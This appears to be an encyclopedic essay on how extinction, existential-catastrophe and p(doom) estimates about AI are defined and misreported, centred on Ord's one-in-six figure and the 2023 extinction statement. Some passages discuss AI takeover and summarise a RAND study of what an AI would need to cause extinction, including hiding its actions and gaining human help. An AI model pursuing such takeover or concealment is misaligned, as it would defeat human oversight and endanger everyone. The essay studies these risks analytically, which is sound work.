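# Extinction Language and Existential Risk Estimates in Public Statements about AI

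## What "extinction", "existential catastrophe" and "doom" each cover

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) often speak of human extinction. Many of the probabilities cited in the same debate are for what researchers call existential catastrophe, a broader category that covers any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, whether or not anyone survives. Estimates of one are easily misreported as estimates of the other. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in ten, and AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported it in those terms. Five years later, ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the field, gave the same number as Ord's "one in ten likelihood of extinction from unaligned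 artificial intelligence", meaning AI whose goals differ from those people want it to have. Someone who read only that sentence would think Ord sees a one-in-ten chance that AI kills everyone, but his figure also includes catastrophes that people survive.

Early in the survey, ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios" as well as extinction. He warns that he may use "extinction risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably, because he is only concerned with scenarios that bear on extinction. But Ord's one-in-ten estimate still includes collapse and dystopia, even when the discussion is limited to extinction.

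### Extinction, and what Bostrom and Ord added to it

Human extinction, the death of every human being, is a very strict condition. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone, in all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Ord made a similar point about nuclear winter in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018), noting that researchers say maybe 90% of people could die but generally do not say that it would kill everyone.

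*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that explains why some people consider extinction far worse than a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Most people think the step from peace to 99% is bigger than the step from 99% to 100%. Parfit thought the second step was very much bigger, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and only total extinction forfeits all of that. If the lost future is what makes extinction so bad, then an event that ruins the future but leaves people alive might be about as bad.

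The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already built that thought into a definition. An existential risk, according to Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, is one where the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Nobody has to die for the part after "or" to apply. He sorted the possibilities into four groups:

- **Bangs:** intelligent life goes extinct in a relatively sudden disaster.
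- **Crunches:** human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", his word for a far more advanced condition.
- **Shrieks:** posthumanity arrives, in a form that realises only a sliver of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value.

A badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) appears twice in this list. As a bang, it annihilates humankind, for instance by converting the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem. As a shriek, it takes over and carries out its faulty goals, but Bostrom does not specify that everyone dies. "AI takeover" therefore describes a cause that may or may not lead to extinction. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to assign a probability below 25% to the hypothesis that "an existential disaster will do us in".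 That figure covers all four groups, although "do us in" sounds as if it refers only to the bangs.

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and distinguishes three types. In extinction, everyone dies. In an unrecoverable collapse, civilisation falls and never comes back; Ord's example in 2018 was a permanent return to a pre-agricultural state. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but permanently in a terrible form; here he imagined the Nazis achieving their thousand-year Reich and it then lasting a million years.

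Ord counts some outcomes as existential catastrophes that would not look like catastrophes. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by Michael Aird for Convergence Analysis, collects the relevant passages from *The Precipice*. These outcomes include a world that locks in a single fundamentalist religion and one that permanently gives up further technological progress. Such a world could be peaceful and full of people. Ord leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone and very little remain.

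The word "existential" invites confusion because it is "evocative of extinction", as Ord said in 2018. He thought that even people within effective altruism, the philanthropic movement where the idea is most familiar, often misunderstood the term. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* reports that the literature uses it more often for the end of the species than in Bostrom's sense. That usage continues in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), where the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes "x-risk" for the risk of extinction by AI, though he tells readers so at the start.

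### Disempowerment and lock-in

Disempowerment is the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, which people may survive. Ord explained the worry by comparing humans to gorillas. Gorillas still exist, but whether they flourish depends on what humans choose, because humans have the intelligence and therefore the power. He argued that if people build systems that are smarter than humans and have their own motivation and initiative, those systems would by default be in control.

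An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, is the obvious route to disempowerment, and it may or may not kill people. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, distinguished losing control from dying in a post that Axios quoted in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", and in that case "most people could die". He presents the deaths only as a possible result of losing control, and the death of "most people" would not be extinction.

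Which of Ord's three types disempowerment belongs to depends on what follows it. If the AI systems kill everyone, it is extinction. If people live on under an order they cannot change and that wastes nearly everything they might have achieved, it is an unrecoverable dystopia. A world in which AI systems hold power permanently and treat people well is harder to classify. Some would say that self-government is a large part of humanity's potential, while others would say that a long and happy future is most of it. Ord's definition does not settle the matter, because he deliberately declined to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines "our potential".

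Lock-in means that later generations cannot change a regime, a set of values or some other state of affairs. A bad lock-in is also an unrecoverable dystopia. Lock-in does not require AI to have goals of its own. Bostrom, for example, considered a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and use it to impose their idiosyncratic values on the world.

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) uses lock-in to show what a definition based on extinction alone would miss. In its example, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that the eruption was bad, but that most of the damage came earlier, when the regime became permanent. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023),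 the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves describes a variant in which powerful AI makes a world dictatorship permanent and only the dictatorship's inner core knows. Everyone else keeps organising in the hope of winning, perhaps for the rest of human history. This is rational given their evidence, even though the existential catastrophe has already happened.

### How far the two overlap

Most forms of human extinction would also be existential catastrophes, but some might not be, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe concerns Earth-originating intelligent life. His 2013 paper explicitly distinguishes this from *Homo sapiens*. If the species changed itself so much that it became another one, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". Greaves extends the point to AI. She argues that if AI replaced humans and had the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter, the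 replacement need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She adds that even an AI without feelings might go on to create many other beings whose lives go well.

The weight to give that case is a matter of judgement. Ord allowed in 2018 that a successor species might be something like humanity's "mind children", but he thought it more likely that the successors would pursue some trivial purpose, since nobody has much idea how to build AI with moral status. If he is right, the exception is small. The following cases show the possible combinations.

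| Outcome | Human extinction? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| A disease kills everyone and nothing of comparable worth follows | Yes | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and the survivors never get beyond subsistence | No | Yes |
| A surveillance state holds the whole world for good | No | Yes |
| AI systems hold power for good and treat people well | No | Open to dispute |
| Humans die out and worthy successors carry on | Yes | No, on Bostrom's wording |
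| A war kills 90% of people and the survivors rebuild | No | No |

A probability of existential catastrophe therefore has two parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction that destroys the potential) + P(the potential destroyed while people survive)

Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to existential catastrophe from AI, made up of 4% for human extinction and 6% for outcomes that people survive. The extinction share, meaning the fraction of the estimate that is human extinction, is 40%. Suppose she also gives 1%, outside that 10%, to humans dying out and leaving worthy successors. Her probability of human extinction is then 5%, and a headline announcing a 10% chance that AI kills everyone would double that figure. If another forecaster's 10% were made up of 9% for extinction and 1% for outcomes that people survive, the same headline would be only slightly off. Readers can't tell these two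 forecasters apart from the 10% alone.

Timing makes catastrophes harder to classify. In the story of the regime and the supervolcano, every human eventually dies, but the case still counts as a catastrophe that people survive, because humanity lost its potential thousands of years before the eruption. For catastrophes with delayed effects, such as climate change, Ord estimates the chance that the point of no return comes within a hundred years, according to a passage that Aird quotes. So even an estimate that covered only extinction would not always be a forecast that everyone will be dead by the stated date.

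### P(doom)

P(doom) is an informal probability that AI brings about some very bad outcome. The term began as shorthand in online rationalist circles and among AI researchers, and became widely known in 2023. Its use surged again in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Many p(doom) figures, unlike Hubinger's, specify neither an outcome nor a period. Some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained that week, and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Speakers also differ on whether the number assumes that someone builds human-level or superhuman AI, and that assumption can change the number a great deal.

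Listing such figures together hides differences in what they cover. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines p(doom) as the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at 10–25%. Amodei had told Axios that there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers extinction but also many outcomes short of it. Shendruk also changes Hubinger's "within the next decade" to "by 2030", which cuts his ten years to about four. Her main complaint, that these numbers are hunches with no data behind them, may well be fair, but it is separate from the question of what each number refers to.

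*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a standard remedy for vague predictions from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He ties the forecast to an objective measure, sets a deadline and waits. Harford notes that waiting is less suitable when the prediction is that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI forecasters estimate the odds of smaller disasters, ranging from the deaths of a thousand people to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. They give less than a 0.5% chance that AI kills about a billion people by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050. These questions are much better defined than p(doom), but they cover different outcomes. The death of a tenth of humanity is not extinction, nor is it an existential catastrophe if the rest recover, and a scale based on deaths would hardly reflect a permanent takeover that killed nobody.

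### Why analysts keep the broad term

One could avoid the confusion by defining existential catastrophe as human extinction. Greaves tries this and finds that the definition needs amending. It has to specify *premature* extinction, because humanity will go extinct eventually, if only in the heat death of the universe. It also has to replace "the human species" with intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth, because belonging to a particular species is not what matters.

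Even the repaired definition omits outcomes that analysts of existential risk worry about at least as much. Greaves lists a war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, a permanent totalitarian regime under which most future people live badly, and climate change that permanently shrinks the Earth's carrying capacity without bringing extinction any closer. She also notes that some philosophers doubt whether premature extinction would be very bad, for example because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to adding happiness. These philosophers would probably still want a word for a permanent totalitarian takeover.

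Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by how probable they are. Greaves refines this. In the version that she leans towards, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

Here V is value, p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports before the event, and p_C is what those probabilities become if we suppose that C happens. X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is some large fraction. In words, the loss of value from C must be greater than α times the loss from immediate extinction. Greaves suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

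Two forecasters could agree on the likelihood of every scenario and still report different probabilities of existential catastrophe if they chose different values of α, the share of the future's expected value that must be lost. Suppose that value is 100, against 0 if humanity died out today, and a dictatorship would reduce it to 30. The loss is 70%, so the dictatorship is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if it is 90%.

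This definition measures other outcomes against extinction, which is only one of the things it covers. Greaves has some sympathy with people who object to using the word "existential" for cases that are not obviously about the existence of anything, but she keeps it for continuity with earlier work.

Even so, speakers don't have to use the broad term in public. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call "existential risk" jargon, say "extinction risk" will be "clear to everyone", and recommend the latter term when it will work. Aird, who cites them, says more strictly that people should say "extinction" when they are specifically talking about extinction. A speaker could take Cotton-Barratt and Ord's looser advice as permission to say "extinction" whenever collapses and dystopias don't affect the point being made, though they do not say whether they intended that.

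Much of the dispute is about whether such permission is reasonable. Equivocation is using one expression in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not. For example, someone might argue that experts put existential risk from AI at 10%, that existential risk is the risk that everyone dies, and that experts therefore see a 10% chance that everyone dies. The 10% estimate uses the broad sense of "existential risk", but the definition is correct only for the narrow sense. Simplification is saying something less exact than one believes because the lost detail does not matter for the purpose. A campaigner who thinks AI might kill everyone or might permanently subjugate them, but tells a crowd only that it might kill everyone, is simplifying if the crowd would have the same reasons to act either way. Her statement is much harder to defend as simplification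 if she attaches a probability that she worked out for both outcomes together.

There are four views on whether public statements about AI use "extinction" accurately. The first is that the best-known warning, the one-sentence statement of May 2023 about "the risk of extinction from AI", meant extinction and gave no estimate that could be inflated. The second is that speakers and journalists have passed off broader estimates as the odds of extinction. The main example is Ord's one in six, which is his estimate for existential catastrophe from all causes. The third is that "extinction" is a fair simplification of what the estimates cover. The fourth is that the word leaves out too much, especially futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

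## The view that the 2023 statement meant extinction and estimated nothing

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be ..." Hundreds of researchers, executives and public figures had signed it.

### How the statement came about

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge and now at the University of Montreal, who later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he "initiated" it. He had worried since 2012 that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and he entered the field hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry. He found that hardly anyone was thinking about the risk. He said that the subject was taboo for most of his career and that researchers feared for their jobs if they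 raised it.

People outside the field didn't take the risk of extinction from AI seriously either. Six weeks before the 2023 statement was released, *Facing ai extinction* (Krueger, 2023) described a White House briefing at which someone asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die" because of AI. The press secretary could not suppress her laughter. Krueger answered that the worry was not crazy.

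The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people already discuss many important and urgent risks from AI, but can find it difficult to voice concerns about some of the most severe ones. The Center wanted to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. A researcher who had kept quiet for fear of being the only one worried could now see from the list of signatories that others were worried too.

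Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, headed that list. The chief executives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic appeared below them, along with Bill Gates, the philosopher Peter Singer and Toby Ord, whose one-in-six figure covers more than extinction. No leader from Meta signed. According to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, the Center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major AI companies, where some employees also signed. Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the first day.

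Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he kept the statement short to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or about what to do. He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". A longer open letter two months earlier had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest AI models, and few people at the leading companies had signed it. Hendrycks also told Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, that he worried people "might object to small details" in a longer text. Meyer suspected a less flattering reason for the list's success, that the statement made no demands and so left the companies free to do as they liked.

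If people with very different beliefs can all sign a sentence, their signatures show little about what any one of them believes. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out on the day of release that the statement did not specify what the risks were or how severe the signatories thought they were.

### The case that there was nothing to inflate

The simplest defence of the statement is that it uses the narrow word "extinction" and gives no probability. A journalist who wrote that its signatories put the chance of extinction at 10% would have had to get that figure from another source.

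There is also good evidence that the organisers meant "extinction" literally. In his testimony, Krueger described a superintelligent AI that takes "the resources we need to survive" for its own goals, which would mean people dying. He then described a different danger, in which the companies do not quickly lose control of their systems but society still replaces people with AI and hands it political power. He later co-wrote a paper on that second danger, "Gradual Disempowerment", and clearly does not use "extinction" as a loose word for both. *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, by Mattila, reports Krueger's own rough estimate that human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. If the statement had included that estimate, it would probably have lost most of its signatories.

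The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) seems to make the same distinction. Hendrycks names "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" there as immediate risks before turning to the risk that future AI systems could threaten human existence. A defender of the statement can argue that the Center treated disempowerment and extinction as separate risks from the start.

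This is weaker evidence than it looks. Permanent disempowerment could hardly be an immediate risk in the way misinformation is. Hendrycks probably meant something smaller, such as people losing work or influence to automated systems, though he does not explain. If so, the release separates present harms from extinction but does not show where he would have put a permanent AI takeover that people survive.

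The release also goes further than the sentence, under the Center's headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that reducing one risk should be a priority alongside reducing others, which is a claim about what to work on, whereas "on scale with" compares the sizes of the risks. Roose made a similar change when he wrote that the signatories wanted society to consider AI a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear war. Neither phrase is a probability, but both are closer to an estimate than the sentence the signatories endorsed.

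### Schneier's retraction

Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed the statement but wrote two days after its release, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he did not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. The headlines had surprised him. He had taken the statement to group AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, as something "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he thought that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was a very low bar. He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" instead of the comparison, and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

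This does not show that the sentence meant something milder. When Schneier finally paid attention to the word "extinction", he took it literally and disagreed with it. He never suggests that it stood for some broader kind of disaster.

His retraction does more to weaken the inference that people who signed the statement believed it. He is one signatory among hundreds, and most of the others presumably read all 22 words. But nobody knows how many of them read the sentence as he did, and people who sign something carelessly do not usually say so publicly. His mistake was easy to make because the sentence ends with pandemics and nuclear war, two familiar dangers that humanity has so far survived.

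### Whether nuclear war belongs in the sentence

Readers of an online forum about AI risk objected to the comparison for the opposite reason. One wrote that nuclear war can't cause extinction and so doesn't belong alongside a danger that can.

They may well be right about nuclear war. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, which does national security research, led a small team that studied whether AI could kill every human. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he reports that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely survive, because humans are too dispersed and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Pandemics are a harder case. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, but Vermeer's team thought someone could probably design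 a combination of pathogens that came close to 100%.

The statement can withstand this objection because it lists pandemics and nuclear war as examples of "societal-scale risks", not extinction risks. The word "other" implies only that extinction from AI is also a societal-scale risk. Someone certain that a nuclear war would leave survivors could sign it without contradicting herself.

She might still find the comparison too weak. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that going from 99% of people dying to 100% is a far larger step than going from none to 99% will think extinction is much worse than any catastrophe with survivors. A second forum reader called this splitting hairs, because not every system of values treats extinction as uniquely bad, and got the reply that recovering from a catastrophe is much better than "lights out, for everyone, forever". They were disagreeing about how bad extinction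 is, which the sentence leaves open.

### Cristianini's objection that there was no path to extinction

Nello Cristianini, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Bath, objected that the Center's list of AI risks did not show how they could lead to extinction. The eight risks listed on its website at the time included weaponisation, misinformation, the lock-in of values, and "enfeeblement", in which people depend on machines so completely that they lose the ability to govern themselves.

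The Center offered more than the list. Shortly before the release, it had circulated Bengio's account of how an AI could come to pursue goals that clash with human interests. In DW's summary, a malicious person might instruct it to do so, people might specify its goal badly, it might adopt harmful subgoals on the way to a harmless goal, or competition among AI systems might favour selfish ones. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI’s Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Hendrycks emailed CBS about "numerous pathways to societal-scale risks", including bioweapons made with the help of AI. Later in 2023, the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter 11* presented a new paper as a full answer to why AI is such a risk. The Center's *AI Risk* page now has broader headings in place of the eight, such as competition between AI developers and failures inside the organisations that build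 AI.

Much of this doesn't answer Cristianini. Bengio's four routes explain why an AI might act against people, but not how that would lead to everyone's death. "Societal-scale" risks, the term in Hendrycks's email, need not be extinction risks.

Vermeer's study is a better reply, partly because he did not set out to provide one. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and ruled out anything short of "a complete wipeout of our species". They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI might spread engineered pathogens and then deal with the communities that had isolated themselves, or it might arrange the secret production of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. It would need four things:

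- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to get human help and hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed.

Krueger would disagree with the first condition. Vermeer wrote that none of his scenarios could happen by accident. In the danger Krueger described to the Canadian committee, people die because an AI takes the resources they live on, even if it does not intend to kill them. Vermeer's team looked at nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, so his finding about accidents does not cover an AI that has already taken over and is using the land and energy for other purposes.

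The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* describes how enfeeblement could lead to extinction. It argues that once people have lost control to AI, they will probably never regain it, so an AI could take as long as it needed to kill them, for instance by ordering one part of the population to kill the rest. This argument seems right. It shows that extinction could follow from the loss of self-government, which is all the statement requires, but it does not estimate how probable that is.

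Cristianini's objection also shows a mismatch between the list and the sentence. People could survive both enfeeblement and the lock-in of bad values, so the Center was worried about more than extinction, but its sentence mentions only extinction. The Center may have been simplifying or just choosing a subject, but it can't have turned a broad estimate into a narrow one, because there was no estimate.

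### What a signature commits a person to

A signatory has to believe at least that the risk of extinction from AI is above zero, because "mitigating the risk" makes no sense otherwise. This is why Schneier could not stand by his signature. But a risk can be above zero and still too small to bother with.

What the sentence actually asserts is that the risk merits priority. To agree, a person has to think that the risk is large enough, and that people can do enough about it, for work on it to rank with preventing pandemics and nuclear war. How large is large enough depends on what she thinks is at stake. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million deaths in expectation:

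0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths among people alive today, and a signatory who counts only those people would struggle to call that a global priority. If she also counts all the generations that would never be born, a much smaller probability might be enough. Two signatories could therefore agree with every word of the statement and have probability thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand.

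People could sign the statement without thinking extinction was likely. Krueger puts the probability above 50% on the present course. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who also signed, appears at 2% in a list of estimates that Rethink Priorities cites. Bill McKibben, the climate campaigner, explained his signature to Meyer without mentioning likelihood. He had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and he hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

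Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the statement to 2,407 American adults a few days after its release and asked them for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, it estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. Since 59% agreed and half gave an estimate of 15% or lower, at least 9% must have done both, and the true overlap is probably much larger. Many people evidently think that something can be a global priority without being likely.

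Signing the statement might also commit people to a view about timing. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. In their view, if the signatories thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should have shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories instead thought systems that dangerous were a long way off, as Lazar and colleagues believed most did, then harms already under way, such as inequality and the abuse of AI by governments and companies, should come first.

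The dilemma leaves out dangers that are distant but take a long time to prepare for. Hendrycks had this kind of case in mind when he said in the press release that pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19". It would have made sense to prepare for one in 2015 without expecting it in 2016. Lazar and colleagues could still answer that current harms deserve more attention, and the statement contains no ranking that contradicts them. In any case, fewer people now think the danger is far off. Krueger told the Canadian committee that superintelligent AI may be about five years away, and Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is for the next decade.

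Lazar and colleagues also took "risk from AI" to imply an AI system acting on its own, and complained that this ignores people who misuse AI. But the phrase can include misuse. Hendrycks's examples included bioweapons, and extinction caused by an AI-designed pathogen would still count, whoever released it.

### The claim that 61% of Americans agreed

The Center did cite one number in its press release. It wrote that the statement "affirms growing public sentiment", citing a recent poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI "threatens humanity's future".

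The number comes from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 adults in mid-May 2023. The Reuters story, which the Inquirer ran as *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), paraphrases the question in several ways. It reports that 61% believe AI "could threaten civilization" and, elsewhere, that 61% believe it "poses risks to humanity", while 22% disagree and 17% are unsure. None of the paraphrases mentions extinction. Someone who expected AI to destroy democracy or cause mass unemployment could have agreed with any of them.

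The Center reported the figure much as the Reuters headline did, without the "could" that appears in the story. It didn't claim that 61% of Americans expected extinction, but it used the figure to support a statement about extinction, and a hurried reader would easily connect the two. A single poll also can't show that a sentiment is growing. Business Insider went further, writing that 61% of American adults believe AI poses an "existential threat to humanity". If any estimate connected with the statement was inflated, it was the 61% figure, although it measured how many people were worried, not how probable they thought the disaster was.

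### How politicians requoted the sentence

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used the sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. The official text, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* (von der Leyen, 2023), quotes it in full. She introduced it with a remark about "very real threats" and gave no probability. The news agency ANSA (2023) reported it less carefully, saying that the experts had warned of an "urgent need" to mitigate the risk of extinction and leaving out pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories had called for priority, not urgency, which is the distinction that Lazar and colleagues had emphasized.

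Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the sentence just as accurately six weeks later, but to support a different point. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said there is a risk "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then introduced the statement with "indeed", as though its warning about extinction were a warning about losing control. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and mentioned that some experts think it will never happen, so if anything he made it sound less likely than the statement does.

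The Independent's headline, *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023), attributed to Sunak a comparison of the sizes of the risks that he had not made, much as the Center's own headline had done with its signatories. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, reported that Sunak had spoken of a loss of control that could result in extinction. That is a reasonable reading of the speech, but Sunak had only mentioned loss of control and extinction side by side, without connecting them.

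## The view that broader estimates have been passed off as extinction odds: the one-in-six figure

The 2023 statement included no probability that could be misreported, but Ord's *The Precipice* has a table of them. It gives his best guess of the chance that each danger he considered will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, and his total is one in six. Journalists, campaigners and at least one government minister have since cited that total as the chance that humanity dies out.

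### What Ord estimated

| Danger | Chance of causing an existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers of human origin | 1 in 30 |
| Other dangers of human origin, including dystopia | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
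| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

These rows add up to about 19%, or about 18% if the dangers are independent, while one in six is 16.7%. The difference is probably just rounding. Ord said in a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, that he had usually rounded the individual figures to the nearest factor of ten.

According to Aird, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), Ord's row for "other" dangers covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. People would still be alive in a permanent dystopia, so Ord's one-in-six total includes at least some survivable outcomes and can't be a chance of extinction.

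He warned readers not to take the numbers as "completely objective" and said each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means anything from about 3% to 30%. Aird thought even that range sounded surprisingly confident, since people might reasonably still be unsure of the order of magnitude after a decade of work on the subject.

The one-in-six figure also assumes that humanity will make an effort to reduce the risk. In an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*), Ord put the risk at about one in three if people mostly keep ignoring these dangers. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which people will probably remove.

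In the same interview he explained where the one in ten for AI came from. He gave a 50% chance that someone builds something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if so, humanity does not come through the transition in charge of its future:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Neither step requires anyone to die. Ord said, "I'm not claiming that AI is an extinction risk". He doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone, even if it had gone badly wrong, because humans might be the most interesting thing it had access to. It might keep them around as evidence that helped it pursue its own goals. He would still count that outcome as an existential catastrophe.

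Aird noticed something else that Ord had left open. Ord never defines "unaligned AI" precisely, and Aird lists five things the figure might cover:

- AI systems that are not trying to do what their operators want;
- systems that are trying, but make catastrophic mistakes;
- systems that faithfully serve a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- systems that follow the values humanity thinks it has, when those are the wrong ones;
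- systems that cause danger as a side effect, for instance by destabilising nuclear strategy.

Ord mostly writes about AI systems seizing control, but he also mentions deliberate misuse and "a slow slide into an AI-controlled future", in which people hand over more and more power. Aird could not tell whether the one in ten includes the slow slide. A slow slide or a dictator with obedient AI could leave most people alive, so a reader who does not know whether Ord counted these scenarios can't work out how much of his figure refers to extinction.

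### How the one in six became a chance of extinction

In October 2023 The Conversation published an article by Steven Stern, a data scientist at Bond University, titled *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* Stern correctly reports the figure near the top as Ord's chance of "existential catastrophe", but from then on he treats it as a chance of extinction. He describes Ord's table as a list of potential extinction events, and gives the chance of extinction as one in a thousand from climate change and one in ten from AI.

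The change of meaning contributes to a mostly illusory disagreement with Ord. Stern compares Ord's one in a million for asteroids with a calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who put the odds of an extinction-level strike in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's estimate is 300 times higher, but it also covers comets, and impacts that ruin civilisation for good without killing everyone. For asteroids more than ten kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the chance of a strike is about 1 in 1.5 million in an average century. Because astronomers have tracked the known ones, he put the chance for the next century at no more than a hundredth of that. This is at most 1 in 150 million, quite close to Salotti's figure.

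Phys.org and ScienceAlert both republished Stern's article, and the Phys.org version carries no correction.

Reviewers of the book shifted more subtly from existential risk to extinction. In *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, published in the Spectator, Chivers (2020) correctly defines existential risks as risks that everyone will die "or at least that our future will be irrevocably lessened". By the end of the review, he describes Ord as cautiously optimistic "that we shall survive", with a one-in-six chance that we won't. A longer review in The New York Review of Books also introduces the one-in-six figure as existential risk and mentions unrecoverable collapse, but several paragraphs later it gives the same number as the chance that "our species will fail to make it" to the next century.

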